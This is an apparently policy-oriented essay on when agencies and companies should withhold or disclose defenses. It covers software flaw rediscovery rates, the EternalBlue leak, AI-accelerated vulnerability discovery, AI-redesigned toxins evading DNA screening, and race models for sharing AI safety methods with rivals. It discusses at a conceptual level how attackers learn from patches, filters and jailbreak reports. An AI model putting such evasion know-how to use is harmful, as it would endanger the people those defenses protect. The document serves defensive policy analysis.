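An agency that keeps a flaw secret is betting that nobody else will get hold of it. The NSA calls this condition "nobody but us" and may leave a flaw unpatched if it believes only the United States can exploit it. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, gave the example of an encryption weakness that can be exploited only with "four acres of Cray computers in the basement". He argued that the agency had no ethical or legal duty to get such a flaw fixed.

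Few flaws in ordinary software have a barrier like that. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) found that skilled researchers took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit. An ordinary flaw therefore stays exclusive only while others don't know about it, so the test depends on the rate of rediscovery and the chance of theft. A flaw that the agency bought fails the test from the start, since the seller knows it too.

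A company can lose a secret defense in the same ways, but the consequences are different. If a rival works out the same method of blocking jailbreaks, the first company loses its lead, but more users are safe. When an agency overestimates how long a flaw it has kept will stay secret, most of the harm falls on other people, because a criminal gang that finds the flaw can attack anyone who runs the software.

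### Two studies of rediscovery

The two main attempts to measure rediscovery date from 2017. Ablon and Bogart, of the policy research organization RAND, got access to the records of a private exploit-writing group they code-named BUSBY. Some of its researchers had worked for governments, and governments use many of its products, so its collection is a reasonable stand-in for what an intelligence agency might hold. The data covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. For each one, analysts spent 30 to 45 minutes searching databases, mailing lists and security bulletins for signs that the flaw had become public.

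Ablon and Bogart estimated how long a flaw lasts by applying survival analysis to the 127 exploits that had a known discovery date and a clear status. Survival analysis is a method from medical research that allows for patients still alive when a study ends. The average life expectancy was 6.9 years. A quarter of the flaws became public within about a year and a half, and half within 5.07 years, while a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. No feature of a flaw, such as its type or the operating system it affected, reliably predicted how long it would last.

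They also calculated that an agency that checked its stockpile once a year and threw out the flaws that had become public would lose 5.76 percent of it in the median year. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* observed that if agencies' own experience is similar, prompt disclosure brings relatively small benefits.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) instead used public records to count how often two different parties reported the same flaw in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system or OpenSSL. Of 2,679 flaws, almost all of high or critical severity, 340 (12.7 percent) had at least one duplicate report. The rate was 10.8 percent for Chrome and 21.9 percent for Android.

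An earlier version of their paper, published in July 2017, gave higher figures that still circulate. Naked Security, for example, reported more than 4,300 flaws and a rediscovery rate of 15 to 20 percent within a year. Before the end of that month, *What You See Is What You Get* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) acknowledged two mistakes in it. The October revision explains that the team had trusted the "duplicate" labels in Chrome's bug database. Many of the reports with that label came from Google's automated testing system or from one person who had reported the same bug several times.

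The remaining gap between 5.7 and 12.7 percent arises partly because the two teams studied different groups of flaw finders. Ablon and Bogart measured how often the public found flaws that a secretive professional team had already found. Professionals often search by hand for deeply buried flaws, while many public researchers rely on fuzzing, or feeding a program junk data until it crashes. The teams also studied different software. About 60 percent of BUSBY's flaws were in closed-source products, mostly Microsoft's, whereas Herr's team could get records only for open-source software.

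Neither team could observe flaws that a hostile agency or a criminal found and kept secret, which are the cases that should worry a government most. Ablon and Bogart counted only flaws that became public, and Herr and colleagues counted only flaws that someone reported. BUSBY also withheld 20 to 30 exploits as too sensitive, and these may have been unusually long-lived. Herr's team could usually see duplicates only until a patch came out, which can take as little as a week in an open-source project. Even for that period, the records are incomplete. Two groups found Heartbleed within days of each other, but OpenSSL credited only one of them, so the count omits the best-known rediscovery.

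Other features of the Harvard sample could make its rate overstate how often others rediscover the flaws an intelligence agency holds. Companies pay rewards for bugs in these products, which draws many researchers to the same code. People also seem to rediscover less severe flaws more often. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programs, told Herr's team that people had rediscovered 16.9 percent of its most severe bugs and 28.1 percent of those in the next tier.

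Exploit sellers also disagree about how long exploits stay exclusive. One research team told Ablon and Bogart that others found its flaws less than once a year. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, put the average life at about one year and the maximum at three. BUSBY's purchases fit Brown's account better. Of the nine exploits it had bought from outsiders, seven became public, after about 1.4 years on average. The sample is tiny, but the VEP exempts flaws bought under nondisclosure agreements from review, and those may stay secret for the shortest time.

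### From a yearly rate to a stockpile

A small yearly risk of rediscovery adds up the longer an agency keeps a flaw secret. If the chance of rediscovery each year is *r*, the chance that a flaw stays exclusive for *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*. If *r* is 5.7 percent, for example, the chance that a flaw stays exclusive for five years is 0.943⁵, or about 75 percent.

| Yearly rate | Where it comes from | Still exclusive after 5 years | At least one of 50 flaws found within a year |
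|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | Ablon and Bogart, median year | 75% | 95% |
| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues, all four products | 51% | 99.9% |
| 20% | Near the Android rate | 33% | Almost certain |
| 50% | Hypothetical | 3% | Almost certain |

The top row's rate of 5.7 percent a year is lower than RAND's other results imply. In the survival analysis, half of the flaws were public after about five years, but a steady 5.7 percent a year would have left three-quarters of them secret. The median life of 5.07 years implies a yearly rate of about 13 percent, very close to the Harvard figure.

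Two methodological choices probably explain the discrepancy. The yearly calculation kept in the stockpile both flaws of uncertain status and flaws that had vanished when programmers rewrote the code, while the survival analysis left both groups out. The 5.76 percent is also a median, so a few very bad years hardly affect it. Something like 13 percent is therefore a better figure for deciding whether to keep a flaw for several years. The near agreement with Herr's team may be partly luck, since the two studies measured different things.

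The formula also assumes that the risk is the same every year. In both samples it was higher at first. A quarter of BUSBY's flaws lasted less than 18 months, and more than 60 percent of the duplicate reports in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. People probably find the easy flaws early, so the ones that remain are harder to find. An agency could reasonably be more confident about a flaw that has lasted five years than about one it found last week, as long as others keep searching in the same way.

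The last column of the table assumes that the 50 flaws are independent, which is only roughly true. Once someone publishes a flaw in one part of a program, other researchers search the same code and find more flaws nearby. An agency that knows of ten secret flaws in one component might keep them all exclusive for years, then have others discover several in a month.

### EternalBlue and the risk of theft

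A thief can take a whole collection of secret flaws at once, while rediscovery usually exposes only a few at a time. In August 2016 the Shadow Brokers, whose identity is still unknown, began releasing hacking tools from the NSA. Their most damaging release was EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in the Windows feature for sharing files. It let an infected machine infect others across a network without anyone clicking on anything. The Washington Post reported that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaw after learning of the theft.

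Microsoft's patch came out on March 14, 2017, and the exploit on April 14. WannaCry struck on May 12, encrypting files and demanding a ransom. Within two days Europol, the European police agency, counted more than 200,000 victims in at least 150 countries. The attack disrupted about a third of the National Health Service's trusts in England, and Britain's health department later estimated the cost to the service at £92 million. The damage might have been far worse if security researcher Marcus Hutchins had not discovered that registering a particular web address stopped the program from spreading.

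NotPetya followed on June 27. Russian military hackers hid it in an update to Ukrainian tax software, and it spread through the networks of multinational companies. It looked like ransomware but destroyed data. The shipping company Maersk and the drugmaker Merck each lost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion.

These attacks show that even a very capable agency can lose control of a flaw, and that people with no connection to its targets can then suffer. The CIA also lost control of its hacking tools, which WikiLeaks began publishing in March 2017. Hayden had defended the NSA after Edward Snowden's leaks, but he said he could not defend an agency having such powerful tools if it could not keep them in its own hands.

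It is harder to say how much of the damage resulted from the NSA's decision to keep the flaw. Microsoft had released the patch 59 days before WannaCry struck and 105 days before NotPetya did. The NHS organizations that WannaCry infected were running unpatched or unsupported Windows systems, and some would probably have been just as exposed if the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw years earlier. NotPetya also collected passwords from infected machines and used them to reach others, so it could infect even fully patched computers.

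Still, earlier disclosure would probably have helped a great deal. Owners would have had years instead of weeks to install the fix, and many would have replaced old machines with ones that already included it. The Shadow Brokers would then have published an exploit for a flaw that few large networks still had. The theft also gave attackers a working exploit, which they would have had to build themselves if they had only the patch to work from.

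An agency can also expose an exploit by using it. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group linked to China had used variants of NSA tools since March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the group had probably copied the tools after observing them in an attack. None of the researchers who spoke to Ablon and Bogart believed that customers had exposed their exploits this way, but the researchers did not know how customers used them.

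The Shadow Brokers' release offers one small check on the rediscovery studies. Herr and colleagues noted that someone else had already discovered one of five serious flaws in the leak, and the software's maker had patched it. That would be a rediscovery rate of 20 percent, though they warned against relying on so few cases from a stockpile of unknown size.

Nobody can calculate a yearly chance of theft from a few known cases, especially since a careful thief would leave no sign. But even a 5 percent yearly chance would lower a flaw's odds of staying exclusive for five years to 58 percent, from 75 percent without theft, assuming RAND's 5.7 percent annual rediscovery rate. The danger to a stockpile is greater than this average suggests. At that rate, an agency with 50 flaws would lose about three to rediscovery in a typical year, while one successful theft could expose all 50 at once.

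AI companies now hold collections of software flaws that would tempt the same thieves. Anthropic, for example, reports flaws to open-source projects to get them fixed, but anyone who copied those reports would have leads to thousands of flaws that may still be unpatched.

### How AI changes the rates

Since 2017, AI has made flaws much easier to find. The most detailed public figures come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published September 30. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Google counted 5,045 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. Half of the flaws that AI had probably found allowed remote code execution, compared with 26 percent of other flaws. Remote code execution lets an attacker run programs on someone else's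 machine from a distance. Google attributed much of the difference in severity to researchers pointing AI agents at critical systems.

Attackers are also exploiting more flaws. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported that they exploited 141 different flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. Most of the growth came from flaws that were already public, probably because attackers use AI to study patches and work out which flaws the patches fix. In one case, an AI agent from the company Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups joined within a week.

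The number of zero-days exploited, which is better evidence about rediscovery, rose only from eight a month to 11, although it jumped to 22 in August. If AI had already made secret flaws easy for attackers to find, the increase should have been larger. A larger increase may still appear, since defenders often detect zero-day attacks late. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described the first attacker the company had identified using a zero-day exploit that it believed was developed with AI's help. Six months later, Amazon reported that hackers had used AI agents to find and exploit the flaw in MONAI Label.

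Disclosures can double without the rediscovery rate doubling. The rate would double if searchers drew at random from a fixed pool of flaws, because finding twice as many would double the chance of finding any particular one. At twice the Harvard rate, or 25.4 percent, a flaw would have a 23 percent chance of lasting five years. But the pool is growing as people write more software, and it includes more than 1,500 AI-related flaws that Google tracked in 2026. Many of the new disclosures also involve products from a handful of makers, so an agency's flaw in another maker's product may be no easier to find than before.

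The rate could also rise faster than the number of disclosures. One explanation for RAND's low figure is that private and public researchers searched in different ways and so found different flaws. If both now give the same program to the same AI model, they are more likely to find the same flaws. Herr and colleagues made a similar point in 2017 about fuzzing tools, noting that attackers probably also have any tool that is widely available. Even Hayden's example of encryption looks less safe now that two AI companies have separately found cryptographic weaknesses.

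Healey (2026) argued in July, in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, that the ability to find flaws is no longer scarce. About a decade earlier, an automated system called Mayhem had found 250 new flaws in a version of Linux, but it required a specialized supercomputer and a dedicated team. Healey wrote that models such as Anthropic's Mythos have made that ability available to everyone. He expects a period in which attackers overwhelm defenders with new flaws, perhaps followed by a safer one in which defenders have found and patched the old flaws. Either development would shorten the life of a secret flaw, since an agency loses its advantage whether an enemy finds the flaw or the software's maker fixes it.

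Healey also reported that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first confirmed attack has fallen from ten months to three hours in five years, while organizations take 243 days on average to install a patch. These figures cover flaws that are already public, so they do not measure how long a secret one lasts, but they suggest that a theft would now do harm sooner. In 2017, hospitals had four weeks between the publication of EternalBlue and WannaCry to install the update that protected them from the exploit. After a similar leak today, they might have less than a day.

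### The lag between closed and open models

AI companies restrict their strongest hacking models to selected users, so "available to everyone" was an exaggeration in July. The restrictions matter less once there is a comparable open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. Users can remove such a model's safeguards, and its developer cannot see what they do with it. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that these models trail the leading closed ones in cybersecurity by six to seven months.

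That lag roughly indicates how long "nobody but us" can last when it depends on having the best AI. A flaw that only the strongest closed model can find today may be within reach of anyone with enough computing power in six or seven months, whereas RAND put the average life of a secret flaw at 6.9 years. The secret could last longer if nobody thinks to search the affected program, or if finding the flaw is harder than the tests behind the estimate. It could also end much sooner, because rival companies and governments may already have models as good as the finder's.

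The same limit applies to defensive AI. A company that withholds a flaw-finding system from the public can deny attackers that level of ability for perhaps half a year before they can get it elsewhere. The delay is worthwhile if defenders use it to patch their software, but otherwise it mostly postpones the problem.

The old figures are therefore no longer a safe basis for keeping a flaw secret. The 6.9-year life, the 5.7 and 12.7 percent rediscovery rates and the 22 days to write an exploit all describe people working without today's AI models. They are probably the optimistic end of the range. No newer rediscovery rate appears to be public, though software makers could produce one by counting how often two parties report the same flaw, as Herr's team did.

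For now, governments can at least review their secrets more often. The VEP board waits a year before reconsidering a retained flaw, which is longer than open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. If the rediscovery rate were 50 percent a year, the board would have to review each flaw about every 31 days to keep the chance of rediscovery between reviews to 5.7 percent, the annual rate RAND found.

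## When revealing a defense also reveals the attack

The best public-interest reason for withholding a defense is that attackers can learn from it. They can study a patch to find the flaw it removes, or study a filter to find what gets past it. Anyone who withholds a defense for this reason is claiming that sharing it would help attackers more than it would protect everyone else. Outsiders can check that claim at least roughly.

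### What attackers learn from a patch

The VEP's members have to consider that attackers can find a flaw by comparing the patched program with the old one. Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues demonstrated this early on in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008). Their software automatically built exploits from patches for five Microsoft programs, often within minutes. They warned that sending out a patch gradually lets the first people to receive it attack everyone still waiting.

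AI has since made such comparisons easier for people with little skill. By Healey's figures, attacks now begin within hours of disclosure, while organizations take months to install a patch. But most patches don't lead to an attack that anyone notices. In the first eight months of 2026, Google saw attackers exploit well under 1 percent of disclosed flaws, presumably the ones they gained the most from.

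Suppose a company has finished a patch for one of those attractive flaws and fears that releasing it will reveal the flaw to attackers. Let *p* be the chance that attackers would find the flaw without the patch, and *u* the share of machines still unpatched when an attack comes. If release makes an attack certain, and the attack hits every unpatched machine, releasing the patch exposes a share *u* of machines. Withholding it exposes all of them with probability *p*, so release is better when *u* is smaller than *p*. At the yearly rediscovery rate of 12.7 percent that Herr and colleagues found, *p* is about 49 percent over five years. Release is then better if at least 51 percent of machines have the patch when the attack comes.

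Although *p* is only 12.7 percent over a single year, waiting won't keep a company from revealing the flaw to attackers if it means to release the patch eventually. If half of the machines would still be unpatched when the attack came, releasing now exposes 50 percent of them. Waiting a year first raises the expected share to about 56 percent, because attackers may find the flaw in the meantime. A delay helps only if the company uses it to get machines patched faster, for instance by arranging automatic updates or warning hospitals to schedule maintenance.

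This comparison understates the risk of release because an attacker who has found a secret flaw often uses it quietly against a few targets, whereas a published patch can set off attacks on everyone. But it also assumes that every release leads to an attack, which overstates the risk.

### When publishing helps defenders more

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out a more general way to judge whether publishing research helps defenders more than attackers. It followed a dispute over GPT-2, a text-generating model. OpenAI had held back the larger versions in February 2019 because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, and its critics drew on the same field. Aaron Gokaslan, one of two Brown University students who replicated the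 model, objected that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before disclosing them. Shevlane and Dafoe thought both sides had borrowed too readily from the debate over software flaws.

Publishing a defense does little harm if attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or by getting it from one another. Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to set aside the common argument that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. AI models have probably shifted that zone toward less skilled people, since they help with both applying and discovering knowledge.

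How much disclosure helps defenders depends mainly on whether a good fix exists and how fast it can spread. A website's owner can fix the site for all visitors at once, but weak locks have to be replaced one by one. In 2003 a security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Locksmiths called this irresponsible, since the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. Some knowledge hardly helps defenders at all. A centrifuge blueprint, for example, helps a country make a nuclear weapon but doesn't help anyone defend against one.

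These tests favor disclosing software flaws, because attackers may well find the flaws anyway, and a patch removes them and can spread automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe expected openness to help less in AI. Many misuses of AI exploit ordinary social habits, which nobody can patch. Criminals had already used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone, for example, and people can't easily stop trusting a familiar voice. The defenders are also often large companies such as Facebook, which could probably make the same discoveries themselves and so gain less from publication than attackers do.

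Shevlane and Dafoe also doubted that detectors of AI output would solve the problem, because attackers can train against them. Grover's developers filtered the fake news articles their AI model wrote through their own detector. The articles that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe took this as a reason not to make detectors freely available.

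They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases. Their main examples were fake text and fake voices. AI models now also find software flaws, and the usual argument for disclosure still holds for those flaws because someone can write a patch. Their view of how easily patches spread seems optimistic, though, since organizations take months to install them. The point about detectors matters more now than it did in 2020 because many safeguards for AI models are filters that an attacker can practice against.

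### The case against relying on secrecy

Computer security has a tradition of distrusting "security by obscurity", the practice of protecting a system by hiding how it works. The tradition goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher system should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) draw on this tradition to argue for more openness in AI. They accept that hiding a design can make an attack harder, but they object to depending on secrecy because it leaves the flaw in place and prevents outsiders from examining the system and helping to fix it.

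Their best example is anonymization. Organizations used to publish supposedly anonymous data, such as Netflix viewing histories, and researchers showed how to identify people in it. Experts had voiced doubts well before this, but organizations took the risk seriously only after someone demonstrated the attacks. Publishing those attacks looks unwise by Shevlane and Dafoe's tests, since nobody could recall the data already released. Yet it seems to have made organizations more careful with other people's data afterward, a benefit that is easy to miss when judging each disclosure separately.

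Kerckhoffs' principle suits encryption because the owner has to hide only a key, and can change it if an enemy learns it. A filter usually has no key, so anyone who knows exactly how it separates dangerous requests from harmless ones also knows which dangerous ones it will miss. Hall and colleagues concede that people can also game the measure an AI system is optimizing once they know what it is, and that security research offers no good parallel to this problem. They also describe broad support among security researchers for disclosing flaws in stages, as in coordinated disclosure. In practice, then, the two positions conflict mostly over weaknesses that nobody yet knows how to fix.

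### AI-designed proteins and DNA screening

A team led by Microsoft faced this choice in biology. Companies make DNA to order for laboratories, and many of them use screening software to flag orders for genes that could produce toxins or parts of dangerous viruses. In October 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann found that open-source AI tools could redesign the toxin ricin in ways the software didn't reliably recognize. According to *'Up to 100%' of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025), up to 100 percent of the redesigned versions escaped detection in tests with two major DNA companies. A White House biosecurity official called the flaw the first zero-day in AI and biosecurity.

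Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) reported the full study in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in Science. They extended the test to 72 harmful proteins, 62 toxins and 10 viral proteins, and ran the designs through four screening tools. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* put the number of designs, all of which existed only on computers, at roughly 76,000.

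| Test | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Original, unaltered proteins | Nearly all |
| Redesigned versions, one tool before the patches | About 23% |
| Redesigned versions, average after the patches | 72% |
| Redesigned versions most likely to still work, average after the patches | 97% |

The 97 percent figure, which the team had already given in a preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, is the more useful of the two averages because a tool can safely miss a redesigned toxin that no longer works. But the team had to predict by computer which designs would work. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out in Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025) that nobody had made the proteins to check, and added that international treaties might forbid making them.

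The team followed the order of coordinated disclosure. In a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann recalled that the major screening platforms had a fix within a week or two. The team then worked in confidence with screening companies and other partners to test more proteins and improve the patches. This took ten months, according to Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025). Around July 2024, the team told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group of more than 40 companies and other organizations, about the weakness and where to get the updated software. The preprint followed in December 2024 and the *Science* paper on October 2, 2025.

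Deciding what to publish took between a year and a half and two years, much longer than writing the patches. Some experts wanted to publish everything so that others could build on the work, and some wanted to publish very little. The journal's reviewers asked for details that the team had left out. Twist Bioscience, one of the companies, explains in its slides *DNA synthesis screening* that the most risk-averse reviewers often end up with the most influence, because teams tend to cut information until every reviewer is satisfied. The company calls for clearer terms for different kinds of information, from facts that anyone can find with a "trivial web search" to those that only deep experts know.

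Tessa Alexanian of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, said in the podcast that the team decided what to publish by asking, for each kind of data, whether publication would make harm easier than it already was for someone using the open-source tools. This let the team publish more than it had in the preprint. Jacob Beal, who worked on the patches, reasoned similarly in Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* that there was "no point in trying to erect a door behind" people who could repeat the experiment within hours.

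The team held back the redesigned sequences, the record of which ones the tools flagged, and the code. IBBIS keeps these in separate tiers. Researchers who want access give their identity, affiliation and purpose, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Approved users sign an agreement that includes nondisclosure terms. Rejected applicants receive the reasons and can dispute them. The rules also allow IBBIS to release material once the risk subsides. An endowment from the team pays for the program indefinitely.

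The patches have held up so far. In July, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues tried a harder test, reported in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026). Two of the four tools did well without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. The paper cites a laboratory study with harmless proteins, which suggested that current design tools may not be good enough to produce working proteins that escape the patched software. The team still expects better design tools to erode this protection, and the replacements under development are not ready. The patches also have no effect at the DNA companies that don't screen orders.

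Stricter filters would not solve everything. The 2026 review *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a test of BLAST, a standard program for comparing sequences, in which an average of 34 percent of results wrongly indicated a resemblance to dangerous sequences. Companies have to investigate false alarms while customers wait.

The process could be slow partly because few people seem to be trying to order dangerous DNA. James Diggans, head of biosecurity at Twist Bioscience, said in remarks carried by Michigan Public that the company had referred orders to law enforcement fewer than five times in ten years. Software makers can rarely take that long safely. If they worked confidentially on a flaw in hospital software for ten months, criminals, who search such programs constantly, would have a long time to find it.

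### A scale of how much a defense reveals

The DNA team's research produced both patches for screening tools and a record of what each tool had missed. The team offered the patches to the whole screening industry because they protect people and reveal little to an attacker. Only approved researchers can see the record, because it is useful for building better tools but would also be a good guide for an attacker. Many other holders of defenses could divide them in the same way, and the danger of publishing the sensitive part would then be no reason to withhold the rest.

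Defenses can therefore be ranked by how much an attacker could learn from them about harming people who remain exposed.

| What an attacker learns | Example | Sharing that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | A vaccine dose, or a finished standard for moving to stronger encryption | Give it to everyone who can use it, as soon as it is ready |
| That a weakness probably exists | Advice to switch off a software feature | Publish it as routine advice, or warn the most exposed users privately if the urgency would give the flaw away |
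| Where unpatched machines are weak | A software patch | Prepare it in confidence with the maker, release it to all users at once, and hold back technical details while they install it |
| How to avoid the defense | A detector or screening program | Let everyone benefit from it, but show its workings only to operators and independent testers |
| Nearly everything | A detailed list of what a filter misses | Tell whoever can fix the filter immediately, give approved researchers controlled access, and publish when the gaps are closed |

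Fear of misuse doesn't justify withholding a defense in the top row. A hostile group that obtains a vaccine dose can protect its own members, which might matter to a military planner, but the dose doesn't show how to infect anyone else. A finished encryption standard meets Kerckhoffs' test because its users stay safe even when attackers read the standard. A holder who withholds either one needs another justification, such as scarcity or a lead over a rival.

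A detector is harder to classify because people can benefit from it without possessing it. A screening company can check orders for every DNA maker in the world while keeping its list of hazards secret. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes free, automated screening that protects customers' privacy. It argues that such a system could persuade governments that had feared putting their own companies at a disadvantage to regulate DNA synthesis. Attackers could still learn from the service by sending it many test orders, so the operator would have to check who its customers are and watch for probing.

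Some tools, such as protein-design models and AI systems that find software flaws, don't belong in any single row, because what an attacker learns from them depends on what the attacker asks. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) propose tiers of access for such biological tools. They argue that managing access makes misuse less likely and provides a basis for overseeing what approved users do. With safety research that makes models more capable, the worry is more about rivals than attackers.

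A defense also moves up the table as people adopt it. Once nearly every machine has a patch, attackers who compare the old and new versions learn how to break into very few machines. A list of a filter's gaps no longer helps them once the operator has closed those gaps. Restrictions should therefore come with a date or condition for ending them, as the IBBIS rules do. Otherwise, a company could keep citing attackers as its reason for secrecy long after the information had stopped being useful to them.

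Keeping the material from the public for a long time may be right only in the bottom row, and even there the holder has to tell someone. A jailbreak report belongs in this row, because the company that runs the vulnerable model needs it and almost anyone else could misuse it. If several companies' models share the weakness, each company needs the report.

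## Whether to share defenses with a rival

A state may withhold a defense because a rival would benefit from it, even if attackers could learn nothing from it. For example, a better method for keeping AI systems under control could make a rival's military AI more useful as well as less likely to cause an accident. The state then has to judge whether the rival would be more dangerous with unsafe AI or with safer AI that makes it stronger.

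US policy aims first to stay ahead in AI. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), a presidential memorandum of June 5 known as NSPM-11, promises a "decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". It directs the State Department to plan how to share with allies intelligence findings about foreign AI threats. An executive order signed three days earlier directs agencies to extend defensive cyber tools to state and local authorities and to critical infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). NSPM-11 does not provide for giving defenses to a rival, at least outside its classified annex.

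The case for withholding rests on four premises:

1. A lead over the rival matters.
2. The defense contributes to that lead.
3. Sharing it would speed up the rival or make it bolder.
4. An unprotected rival would do the holder less harm than losing the lead would.

Whether to share depends on the fourth premise, because the other three only explain the downsides of sharing. All four are true of only some defenses.

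### What a lead is worth

One objection to the first premise is that AI leads don't last. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about half a year in cybersecurity, and a rival state's own laboratories may be even closer. Supporters can reply that even a short lead gives the leader time to be careful.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this idea mathematically. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and its speed is its ability minus its safety level. The fastest team wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 losing is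 as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's abilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the other team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. Overtaking is worthwhile if *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which is what the other team gets by letting the leader win. The leader can prevent this by keeping its safety level no higher than Δ/*e*. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity *e* of 0.6, that level is 0.5, which means an even chance of disaster. At the same enmity, a lead of 0.6 would let the leader be completely safe, while a lead of 0.15 would leave a 75 percent chance of disaster.

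This result supports withholding anything that would shrink the lead. But halving the enmity to 0.3 would also let the leader be completely safe with the same lead, and a state that refuses its rival a badly needed defense may well increase the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger can grow when more teams join the race and when teams know more about one another's abilities. The second finding is a reason to avoid exchanges that reveal how far each side has got. However, their model assumes that safety always slows a team down, so it leaves out methods that make an AI safer without slowing its builder. Those are the defenses a leader could most easily share.

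### Which defenses add to a lead

The second premise is true of some safety techniques. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a company trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, makes models safer and also makes them better products. A patch for hospital software, by contrast, does not improve the recipient's AI. The holder can still lose an advantage by sharing the patch if its spies were using the flaw, but the VEP already exists to weigh that loss.

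Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined which kinds of safety research carry the least danger for states that distrust each other. They considered four risks:

- Joint work could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere.
- It could improve the rival's capabilities relative to the holder's.
- It could expose sensitive information, such as the weak points of a country's digital infrastructure.
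- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes sensitive information | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
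| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols do best because writing them mostly means putting shared knowledge into an agreed form, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for guarding a model's weights. States can still use the process to favor their own companies. Verification means checking claims about AI, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. The partners can limit what they reveal by agreeing in advance on what to check. The Open Skies Treaty did this by allowing surveillance flights over other members' territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

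Evaluations are riskier to share because testers need specialist knowledge of weapons to find out whether a model could help someone build one. The methods they use to draw out a model's full ability could also help a rival get better performance from its own models. Shared infrastructure ranges from testing software, which reveals little, to computing clusters, which a partner could use for other purposes.

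No area rates worse than moderate on any risk. But the ratings are expert judgments, and Bucknall and colleagues did not compare the benefits of working in each area. The safest area could be one of the least useful, since an agreed definition of an incident protects nobody until someone acts on the reports. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) similarly concludes that discussing risk management protocols or incident reporting may be safer than discussing technical matters.

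The same four risks can help sort finished defenses. A patch for software that both countries use rates low on all of them, as long as the recipient can inspect it. A training method that makes AI agents more obedient could rate high on the first two, because armies and companies would trust such agents with more work.

### How much sooner the rival would have it

Sharing a defense speeds up a rival only by the time it would otherwise have needed to get an equivalent. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this effect. In the model, a company has a dual-use AI, such as one that finds software flaws, and a planner weighs the benefits and harms to society of restricting or releasing it. While the AI is restricted, capable adversaries such as state agencies and ordinary defenders such as hospitals look for a substitute. Each group finds one at a constant rate λ, so its average wait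 is 1/λ years and its chance of still having no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). Release therefore adds *q* × e^(−λ*t*) to a group's expected capability at time *t*, where *q* is how useful the AI is to that group.

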